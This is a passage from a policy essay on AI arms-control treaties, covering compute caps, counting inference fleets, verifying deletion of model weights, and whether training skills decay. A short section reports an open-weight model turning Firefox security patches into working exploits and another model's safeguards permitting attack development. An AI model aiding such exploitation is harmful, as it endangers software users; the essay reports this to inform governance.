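They also related the score to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Together, the two estimates imply that halving computation would shorten the time horizon by about 35 percent, and that a threefold cut would halve it. This result is rough because the estimated effect of computation is very uncertain. Since the same halving changes total loss by 1 percent, reducible loss by 13 percent and the time horizon by about a third, a treaty to halve "capability" would have to specify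 a scale.

### Different skills at the same level of computation

Two developers with equal computation can also produce models with different abilities. The link that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found between loss and ability holds only for models trained on the same data, so a model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels can have the same loss and very different skills.

Commercial models already show this kind of specialisation. Ho and colleagues used each model's capability score to predict its results on individual tests, which worked well for most tests. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence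 that the companies optimise for different skills.

The gap between American and Chinese models also varies by subject. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models were especially far behind in areas such as cybersecurity. It gives the leading American model's score on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 as 65 and the leading Chinese model's as 47. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, so part of the gap depended on which tests the index included.

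A developer forced to cut computation could therefore choose which capabilities to reduce. It could train on less poetry and fewer languages but keep all the code. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy uses, and think the narrow ones could advance alone. If a rival's skill at cyberattacks or AI research prompted the treaty, halving the rival's computation could leave that skill nearly intact.

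### Two countries that both halve

Suppose one country has ten times the computation of another, and both halve what they use to train their best model. A tenfold gap is plausible, since Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the same American advantage. If we set the weaker country's reducible loss before the cut at 1.00, the stronger country's is 0.70 with the original exponent.

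After the cut, the weaker country's loss is 1.11 and the stronger one's is 0.78. The ratio of computation is still ten to one, but the weaker country's loss has risen by 0.11 and the stronger one's by 0.08, so the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.33.

Whether the weaker country has given up more depends on the scale. On Ho and colleagues' scale, both countries lose 0.12 points. On METR's scale, if the weaker country's best model could handle tasks of 4 hours, the stronger country's could handle tasks of about 17. Halving computation would reduce these to 2.6 and 11 hours, so the weaker country would lose 1.4 hours and the stronger about 6. Each delegation could choose the scale on which its own loss looked larger.

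The practical effect depends on which abilities lie in the range each country crosses. The table assumes that abilities appear abruptly once reducible loss falls below some level.

| Level at which the ability appears | Stronger country (0.70 to 0.78) | Weaker country (1.00 to 1.11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 1.05 | Keeps it | Loses it |
| 0.90 | Keeps it | Never had it |
| 0.75 | Loses it | Never had it |

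An ability at 0.75 disappears altogether, which is the goal of a treaty to reduce danger. An ability at 1.05, which both countries had, becomes a monopoly of the stronger one. In a phased reduction, the stronger country would keep that monopoly until the fourth halving, when it had cut its computation to a sixteenth. With a tenfold gap, the stronger country loses any ability that depends on loss in this way a little over three halvings after the weaker one does. The weaker country would therefore have a strong reason to ask the stronger one to make the first few cuts alone.

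The effect of halving warheads is easier to predict. If two countries with 1,000 and 100 warheads dismantle half of them, they are left with 500 and 50, and the ratio is again unchanged. Each country can now strike about half as many targets, because the warheads it gave up were as good as the ones it kept. Equal percentage cuts can still hurt the weaker side, since 50 warheads may be too few to survive a surprise attack, but its military planners can estimate that risk before their government signs. When a country halves its computation, it gives up the least useful half and finds out afterwards which abilities it has lost.

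### What a limit would cost the leader

The stronger country might also consider limiting itself alone. In December 2026, ChinaTalk analyzed how this would affect the United States. American companies have about 16 times as much AI computation as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates from past experience that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is only about seven months, because Chinese developers save effort by imitating American ones. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, and concludes that the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead by limiting computation, but probably not all of it.

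A sixteenfold advantage in computation is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months, close to the two and a half months from the benchmark scores. If the United States halved its computation and China did not, the expected lead would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If imitation kept closing half of that gap, the actual lead would fall from about six and a half months to about five. Only a cut to a sixteenth would erase the advantage in computation. These figures come from years in which methods improved along with computation, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if methods stood still.

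The United States has also tried to reduce China's share. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examines an American rule of November 2026 that restricts the chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. The authors expect that, by the end of 2028, each 10 percent of this rented computation that the rule actually stops will put China's supply for frontier training a little over a month behind where it would otherwise be. They caution that the gap in capability is probably narrower than the gap in computation.

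Converting a cut into months helps only if a government knows how many months it can spare. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is mainly psychological, and that the implicit answer is always a larger lead. If she is right, a better formula for the effect of a cut would not make the cut much easier to accept.

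### When the direction of change is enough

Defenders of compute limits can reply that a treaty does not need capability to fall in proportion to computation, as long as less computation never produces a more capable model. New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead was not proportional either, and the treaty still worked.

Prediction error falls as computation increases, provided that developers use their computation well. Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, had 280 billion weights but only about 300 billion training tokens, far too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. By the corrected formula, a developer with half of Gopher's computation could have matched its prediction error by choosing the best balance of weights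 and tokens. A country with badly designed training runs could therefore halve its computation without increasing prediction error if it improved their design.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance falls and then recovers as models grow. A cut in computation could improve a model at such tasks. They are a minority, and a treaty could probably work despite them, but its drafters could not promise that every ability would decline.

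With these reservations, a monotonic relation between computation and capability is enough for a treaty that aims to stop models from becoming more capable. If the treaty caps computation below what the best existing models used, and methods do not improve, new models will not overtake them. Nobody needs to know which abilities more capable models would have. A monotonic relation is also enough for two countries that mainly want to preserve their ranking, since equal percentage cuts leave the country with more computation ahead.

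Planning a treaty to gain time requires a rough estimate of how long a cut in computation would delay progress, and the estimates of two and a half to three months per halving may be good enough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers slower growth in computation rather than a cut, and assumes that the time horizon of OpenAI's models grows in proportion to the growth of the company's computation. The resulting delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher reliability, so a limit would delay the most distant abilities the most.

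Equal sacrifice is harder to achieve, because the two countries would have to agree on one scale of capability. Removing a dangerous ability that already exists is harder still. The parties would know that capability falls as computation is cut, but not whether one halving would be enough or six. They would have to test the best permitted models after every cut, keep cutting until the ability was gone, and delete the older models that still had it.

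## Counting the AI systems in use

A model does nothing until somebody runs it. Inference is the part of AI most like a deployed warhead, because the owner can use it today. New START counted the warheads on missiles but not those in storage.

A treaty could count inference in at least four ways. It could measure the installed capacity of the chips that run models, in FLOP/s, or the models' output, in tokens per day. It could count the copies of a model running at the same time, which is what people mean by "millions of AI workers". Or it could count the people served or the tasks completed. Simple arithmetic connects the four measures, but a fleet of AI systems can grow tenfold on one and stay the same on another.

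### How many copies a fleet can run

A model with P active weights needs about 2P operations to produce one token. A copy that produces s tokens per second therefore needs 2P × s FLOP/s, and the number of copies is

copies = (N × H × U) / (2 × P × s).

N, H and U are the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation, as in the formula for training.

A model with 100 billion active weights needs 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s per copy to produce 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes as roughly the slowest speed that users accept. An H100, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could run 143 copies at full utilisation. It could run 7 to 43 at the 5 to 30 percent utilisation that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumed for OpenAI.

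Memory bandwidth causes much of the loss. Operators can serve many users with each read of the weights, but each conversation also has its own cache of intermediate results for all the text so far. The chips must read the whole cache for every new token, and users cannot share it.

Suppose eight H100s share the example model and achieve half their rated memory speed. To give every copy 35 tokens per second, they must finish a round every 29 milliseconds, in which time they can read about 380 gigabytes. Reading the weights uses 200 gigabytes, leaving 180 for caches. If each cache is 2 gigabytes, the server can run about 90 copies, or 11 per chip. If long documents push each cache to 10 gigabytes, it can run 18, or about two per chip.

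Half the rated speed may be optimistic, since Epoch AI got 30 percent when it fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of another model. At that rate the server would have room for only 15 copies with the smaller cache, and the operator would have to spread the weights over more chips or store them in fewer bits.

The same effect shows up at the scale of the whole industry. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with published weights. They could produce 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding work, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. If each copy of the model produces 35 tokens per second, the same chips could run about 570 million copies with the shortest prompts and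 about 14 million with the longest.

### One fleet, several totals

The next table applies the formula to a fleet of 100,000 H100s, with a peak speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Each chat user receives four 4,000-token messages a day, close to what Epoch AI assumed for ChatGPT. Each engineer uses a million output tokens a day, Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's employees. The table leaves out the computation needed to read prompts, so the real totals would be lower.

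| Use of the fleet | Tokens per day | Copies at 35 tokens per second | People served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 100 billion active weights, 30% utilisation | 13 trillion | 4.3 million | 810 million |
| Coding agents with long prompts, same model, 5% utilisation | 2.2 trillion | 710,000 | 2.2 million |
| The same agents, model with 10 billion active weights, 5% utilisation | 22 trillion | 7.1 million | 22 million |

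If a treaty halved the number of tokens or copies allowed, the owner could comply by changing from the smaller model to the larger one, without switching off any chips. If it halved the number of users allowed, the owner could drop its chat customers and keep all its agents.

A token count also needs rules about which tokens to include. Google said it was handling 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, very likely counting prompts as well as answers. Epoch AI calculates that if prompts were eight times as long as answers, only about 130 million of those tokens per second were output.

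Converting tokens into workers also requires an assumption about how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that output equals the work of about 80 million people. If the conversion is instead based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks, the output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and stressed that these AI workers could do only tasks that AI can already perform.

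A few months later, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated 6.8 million digital employees worldwide. One of its methods divides the industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of one digital employee's tokens. This method measures what customers pay for, while Epoch AI tried to measure what the chips produce. Both figures depend on how many tokens a unit of useful work requires, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes as poorly measured.

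Anthropic has published a count of agents it uses internally. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. If each agent were a copy of the example model running at 35 tokens per second, together they would need 700 to 4,200 H100s. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the agents would take up less than half a percent of that computing power.

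This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, and one with ten times as many active weights would need ten times as many chips. Agents also spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish. But even a few percent of the fleet would be a small share for a workforce of this size. *Counting AGIs* puts the number of human researchers behind recent AI progress between a few thousand and tens of thousands. Anthropic's agents are not equivalent to them, since they led only 26 percent of the company's research work and did none of it fully autonomously. If later agents were equivalent, the chips at the low end of the estimate would fit in a building with the same chillers as a hospital.

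### More computation for each answer

Inference also affects how good a model's work is. The simplest way to improve the work is to try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct solution, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 99 percent. The gain is usually smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent. Someone must also be able to recognise success, which is possible for many of the tasks that worry governments, such as hacking, where the attacker knows whether a break-in worked.

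In late 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, on 100 visual puzzles at two computation settings. Strange Loop Canon reports that o3 used 33 million tokens in the first setting and 5.7 billion in the second, about 170 times as many. It scored 75.7 percent in the first and 87.5 percent in the second. With the same weights, the model failed about half as often when it used more computation.

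More recent results are larger but harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research and let them share their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of computation and closed 97 percent of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The experiment shows what a modest amount of inference can achieve, but without a run by a single agent, there is no way to tell how much the other eight contributed. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on a test of scientific work where its predecessor scored 24.7. R&D World notes that the new model used more tokens to achieve these gains, but it had also received different training, so the effect of the extra tokens can't be isolated.

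These methods let a developer replace some training with inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Ansari uses the hundredfold saving as an illustration and does not measure it for any particular model, but a ceiling on training would give developers a strong reason to look for such savings.

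Inference used in this way is difficult to reduce. Halving a fleet roughly halves the work it can do, which is closer to the effect of halving warheads than the effect of any limit on training. But the owner can still devote as much inference as before to its most important problem and take the whole cut from other users. Even if it halved the attempts on that problem from 100 to 50, the chance of success in the example would fall only from 99 to 92 percent.

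### What the law asks and what operators record

No major threshold regime limits inference or requires anyone to report how much they do. Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that all three base their obligations on training computation rather than inference. The California and New York laws, which the comparison leaves out, also define frontier models by training computation. Some of the duties under these laws, such as reporting incidents, apply to models in use, but they don't depend on how many copies a developer runs.

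Rules are lacking even though data is available. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already have a commercial basis, mostly because companies need them for billing and security. The table lists six of them, with Ansari's judgement of how well each would work against a state that runs its own models.

| Method | Readiness | Against a state running its own models |
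|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | In commercial use | Inadequate |
| Quotas on requests or tokens | In commercial use | Partial |
| Suspending a customer or retiring a model | In commercial use | Inadequate |
| Sealed hardware that certifies which model ran | 2 to 3 years away | Partial |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an output | 5 to 10 years away | Inadequate |
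| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative | Inadequate |

None of the 20 methods was rated adequate against such a state, and 17 were rated inadequate. Nearly all of them depend on an honest operator, and a government with its own data centres can falsify its logs. The partial rating for quotas is probably too generous, because it assumes that even a state would need a commercial platform to operate at scale. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

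A treaty would need evidence that does not come from the operator's own software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get it. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors rerun samples of that work, and power meters or similar sensors show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation, but the technical methods need substantial research before they could withstand an operator determined to cheat.

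Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. That scope fits training runs better than inference. A cyberattack could take only a weekend, and by the estimate above, running 30,000 agents might require fewer than a thousand chips.

Privacy is also a constraint, though more for some of the four units than for others. An inspector can count chips or tokens without reading anyone's messages, but to count tasks, the inspector would have to know what customers asked for. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveilling communications.

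### A speed limit for AI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping both how fast AI systems operate and how much computation is used to create them. In the March 2025 version, no system could produce output at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the total computation behind any output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The reporting threshold for speed corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, and the speed cap to about 100,000.

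The cap on total computation is broader than the thresholds in current law. It covers the training of any larger model from which a smaller one learned, which the European Commission exempts, and the inference used to produce the answer. The inference would rarely matter, because a system running at the maximum speed would need to work on one answer for 116 days to use 10²⁷ FLOP.

The speed limit depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre defines the rate as the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time since the last one, and includes every calculation that could have changed that output. A million separate conversations on one cluster cannot change one another, so on a strict reading each has its own, very small rate, and a company could run any number of copies that never communicated. Aguirre also suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation,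 in which case a company could stay under the limit by dividing its fleet into smaller clusters.

Under the strict reading, agents that share their findings would also count as one system. This fits Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway superintelligence rather than limiting the total number of AI workers. The limit would still be loose. A cluster at the cap could run between 710,000 and 4.3 million copies of the example model. On the earlier assumptions, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would use at most about 4 percent of the cap.

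Aguirre would enforce the limits through the chips. Each chip could connect only to others on an approved list, which would restrict the size of a cluster. Each chip could also need a new licence after a set number of operations, so an authority could switch a model off by withholding the licence. Aguirre concedes that faster chips and better algorithms would make the limits harder to maintain, and that the limits would probably have to be quite low to prevent AI that could severely disrupt society.

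### Off today, on tomorrow

An operator can shut down its running AI systems in minutes, so a treaty could cut inference faster than anything else. The operator can restart them almost as fast, because it only has to load the weights back into the chips' memory. By contrast, a navy has to bring a submarine into port before it can put warheads back on the submarine's missiles.

Chips idled by a limit on inference could be used for other work. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and it split its computation that year roughly evenly between serving customers and research, according to Epoch AI. If a treaty halved inference but did not limit training, OpenAI could move about 435,000 H100-equivalents to research, increasing its research capacity by half. A limit on inference would therefore have to be paired with a limit on training or with seals on the idle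 machines.

Most of the people who would notice the cut are civilians. OpenAI serves around a billion users. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 found more than 3,000 kinds of work task in conversations with Claude, and the most common were mostly coding tasks. A government could meet its quota by restricting these users while its armed forces and intelligence agencies kept all the AI systems they had. It could also switch civilian servers to military use, because the same servers can run a chatbot one day and a team of hacking agents the next.

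The four units do differ on the first three of the five tests.

| Unit | Can inspectors tell the items apart? | Can other parties observe them? | Does the count follow capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Yes, with a conversion table for chips | Large sites, from outside | Loosely, because it ignores which model runs |
| Tokens per day | Yes, with rules for prompts and model size | Mainly through the operator's records | Poorly, because small models produce more tokens |
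| Simultaneous copies | With difficulty, since one set of weights serves many conversations | Mainly through the operator's records | Fairly well for the volume of work, if the model stays the same |
| Users or tasks | With difficulty, since both vary enormously in size | Only with access to customers' records | Hardly at all |

All four fail the fourth test, because switching a system off destroys nothing. On the fifth test, the time to rebuild depends on what happens to the chips. Rebuilding takes minutes if the chips stay in their racks. If the parties seal or destroy them, it takes as long as breaking the seals or buying replacements, but the parties are then counting chips instead of AI systems. The treaty would also have to restrict new chips, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold each year, which would make up for a halving in about seven months.

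## Model weights and know-how, which can be copied but not recalled

An operator who shuts down an AI system can restart it within minutes because the weights are still on a disk. A deeper reduction would require the parties to delete the weights too, and perhaps to give up the knowledge of how to make new ones. Both are information, so a party can destroy one copy in front of witnesses and keep another.

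### One model, thousands of copies

GPT-5.5 is one model in the sense that the Minuteman III is one type of missile. Treaty parties could at least count released models in this sense, because each has a name, a release date and customers. Companies also keep models for their own staff, and outsiders may never hear of those.

Nobody could keep a reliable count of the copies. If each server of eight H100s holds its own copy of the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, a fleet of 100,000 H100s holds 12,500 copies in memory, not counting backups. The number changes whenever the operator adds or removes a server, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

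Counting models requires a rule for when two files are the same model. An inspector can record a file's fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole file. But changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint and leaves the model's abilities intact. Developers also build several models from one base model, the product of the main training phase. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it had the same base as GLM-5.2, with every gain coming from later training. If a treaty counted these as two models, a party could meet a quota by deleting near-identical versions. Counting everything built on one base as one model would prevent this, but inspectors would need the training records to apply the rule.

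### Two states destroy their five best models

Suppose the United States and China each agree to destroy their five best models while inspectors watch. The American five would be GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to scores Epoch AI published in May 2026. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.2, against 159.4 for the best of the five. That difference is smaller than the margins of error, so the delegations could argue about which five to include, and the United States would lose little by destroying them.

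The inspectors would then have to confirm that each file was the right model, since either side could offer a weaker one under the same name. They could run the file on sealed hardware and compare its answers with earlier answers from the public service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar check for safety tests, in which secure hardware shows that the tested weights are the ones in use. It cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

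Next, the inspectors could watch technicians shred the drives and check that the public service had stopped. At best, this would show that those drives no longer held the file, but not whether any other drive did. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a few drives in a desk drawer. Even an honest government could not prove that it had kept no copy, so its rival would have to assume that it might have.

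A stored file of model weights is harder to detect than a secret missile because it needs no crew, launcher or maintenance that might give it away. It also does not wear out. Whistleblowers could help, but fewer people might know about a hidden file than about a secret training run, since two or three people can hide a drive and a training run needs a large team. Running a hidden copy requires chips, so inspectors would have a much better chance of detecting its use than its storage.

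Other copies and derivatives would survive even if both governments were honest. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, and the treaty might not cover them. Spies or criminals may have stolen copies. Other companies may have distilled smaller models from the destroyed ones, and such models are hard to identify. For example, according to ignacyr's blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but offered no public proof. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model.

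The time needed to replace a destroyed model depends on what its owner still has.

| What the owner still has | What it must do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden copy | Load the file onto chips | Minutes |
| The base model | Repeat the later training | About two months, judging by the interval between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| Data, code and chips | Repeat the whole run | Four to six months for GPT-6 Astra, by Fithian's estimate |
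| The same, a year later | Repeat the run with methods three times as efficient | Six to nine weeks |

The estimates assume that the owner keeps as many chips as it used the first time, but it might need fewer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 with about eleven times as much training compute, although Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. The comparison is only suggestive because the models come from different companies, but a developer repeating its own work should have an easier task than a rival trying to catch up.

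### Models that anyone can download

The exercise would also be lopsided, because Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models. China would lose nothing if Moonshot deleted its own copies of Kimi K2.6, since anyone who had downloaded the model could send it back. An American company that deleted its only copies of a model whose weights it had never released would lose that model.

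Open models (those with published weights) trail the best closed ones by several months. Epoch AI and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI), have estimated the gap. The estimates for furniture assembly and for GLM-5.3's cyber skills come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lags for CAISI follow from the release dates of the models it found comparable.

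| Ability | Open models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyber (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Cyber (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Several | About 7 months |

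The gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was about three months in October 2025, so that gap may have widened slightly, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months. The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. CAISI's full assessment found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It adds that private testers may run open models through outside services that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

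Developers of open models keep up despite having far less computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as the Chinese developers Z.ai and Minimax combined.

The lag between open and closed models limits how far a reduction can move the frontier back. If every government deleted its closed models tomorrow, the best model left would be the best open one, and the frontier would have moved back by between four and eight months. The lag also limits what cuts in training compute can achieve. If methods stand still, each halving of the compute ceiling would set new models back by two and a half to three months, so after two or three halvings they would be no better than models anyone can already download.

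Banning further open releases would keep openly available AI capability from rising but couldn't lower it. The ban would also have to cover every country with a capable developer, including those outside the treaty.

Restricting chips would limit what people can do with open models. Kimi K3 at two bytes per weight needs the memory of 70 H100s, or about 18 if the operator compresses each weight to four bits. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. A chip treaty that exempted home computers would leave their owners able to run models about a year behind the frontier at the time of the freeze.

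Whether this floor is tolerable depends on which danger the parties want to remove. If they mainly fear a future superintelligence, models a few months behind today's may not trouble them much. If they fear cyberattacks, the floor may already be too high. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop such attacks. The maker of a closed model can quickly tighten its safeguards, but Z.ai cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

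### Custody, hardwired chips and erasure

Developers could make closed weights easier to control by keeping them only in guarded facilities, building them into chips, or letting inspectors confirm that particular devices are empty.

Custody of model weights works best if it starts before training. Inspectors who monitor a facility from the first day of a run can watch every route by which the finished weights might leave, while those who arrive later can vouch only for the period after they arrive. New START likewise began counting missiles at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely, mainly because this would let inspectors account for all the inference done with a model.

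Limiting outgoing data would make a model's weights harder to steal, because the model's answers are much smaller than its weights. At about four bytes per token, a limit of one megabyte per second would allow 250,000 tokens per second, enough for some 7,000 copies of a model writing at 35 tokens per second. Sending out a 5.6-terabyte file of weights at that rate would take 65 days and block all other traffic. Compressed to four bits per weight, the file would still take 16 days. Guards would also have to search people and equipment for drives.

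Companies normally protect their weights from thieves and want that protection to work. Under a treaty, the owner is the party suspected of cheating, and it controls the building, the staff and the network. Foreign inspectors would need a permanent presence in the most sensitive facilities a country has. Even then, a customer could use the answers the facility sends out to train an imitation.

If a manufacturer builds the weights into a chip, as Taalas does, an inspector could count and shred the chips like any others. The count would show how many hardwired copies of a model existed, if inspectors had watched the factory from the start. But the manufacturer needs the weights as an ordinary file before it can make the chip. Unless someone destroys that file and all its copies, the model can still be copied after the chips are shredded.

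Erasure is the most certain of the three measures but also the narrowest. An inspector can fill a device's whole memory with random numbers and then ask for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a device that returns them all has no room for anything else. The test works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has, since a hidden chip could hold the old contents. Proving that one device has been erased would be useful when a server leaves a guarded facility or is converted to permitted work, but it doesn't show that the owner hadn't copied the weights the day before.

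### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

Even if every copy of a model disappeared, its makers would still know how to train another. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that such knowledge can to some extent be lost, even for nuclear weapons, the usual example of a technology that most people assume cannot be uninvented.

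Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied, while tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, cannot be fully put into words. People acquire tacit knowledge by practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. If nobody practises a skill or passes it on, the skill is lost, and later generations have to rediscover it even if they have all the documents. So if states stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, building one would be closer to reinventing it than to copying it.

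Much of the evidence, set out in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), comes from the first atomic bomb. By April 1943 physicists understood its basic idea well, and Eugene Wigner told a colleague that designing one would be easy once they had the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design laboratory at Los Alamos, had thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. They had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, how to shape plutonium, and how to set off a shell of explosive at every point at once. In 18 months they received more than 20,000 explosive castings for test firings.

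The British and Soviet programs both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but they still had to solve many of the problems again. Decades later, Iraq tried to build a bomb. It had plenty of money, searched the published literature thoroughly, and bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs abroad. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs but no bomb. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium.

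Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that nuclear designers at the Livermore laboratory in California once asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and the physicists succeeded. But they did not have to build it, and Los Alamos and Iraq had most of their trouble with building. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle* reports that experts have also doubted whether the United States could quickly and reliably rebuild its old warheads with workers who had never made or tested one.

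MacKenzie acknowledges limits to the argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which encourages anyone who tries to build one. Engineers can learn some of the skills from nuclear power stations or from work on conventional explosives. A crude bomb might also need much less skill than the weapons that states have built. So MacKenzie thinks the loss of skill would make rearmament slower and easier to detect, but governments would still have to control the plutonium and uranium. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, later extended the idea to dismantling the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that supports the weapons.

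### Would AI skills decay?

Training a frontier model involves tacit skill. Someone has to notice that a run is going wrong, guess why, and decide whether to stop a process that costs millions of dollars. Few people have done this at the largest scale, and nobody could practise under a ban on such runs.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they came to trust their computer programs more during the pause, especially as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. AI researchers who could train only small models during a pause would have to rely on scaling laws, much as the designers relied on their programs, and might make similar mistakes in their first large run afterwards.

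One of the stronger reasons to expect AI skills to survive is that the hardwired pause would last only about ten years, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi had a gap of two generations in mind. Most of the people who trained models before the pause would still be working when it ended.

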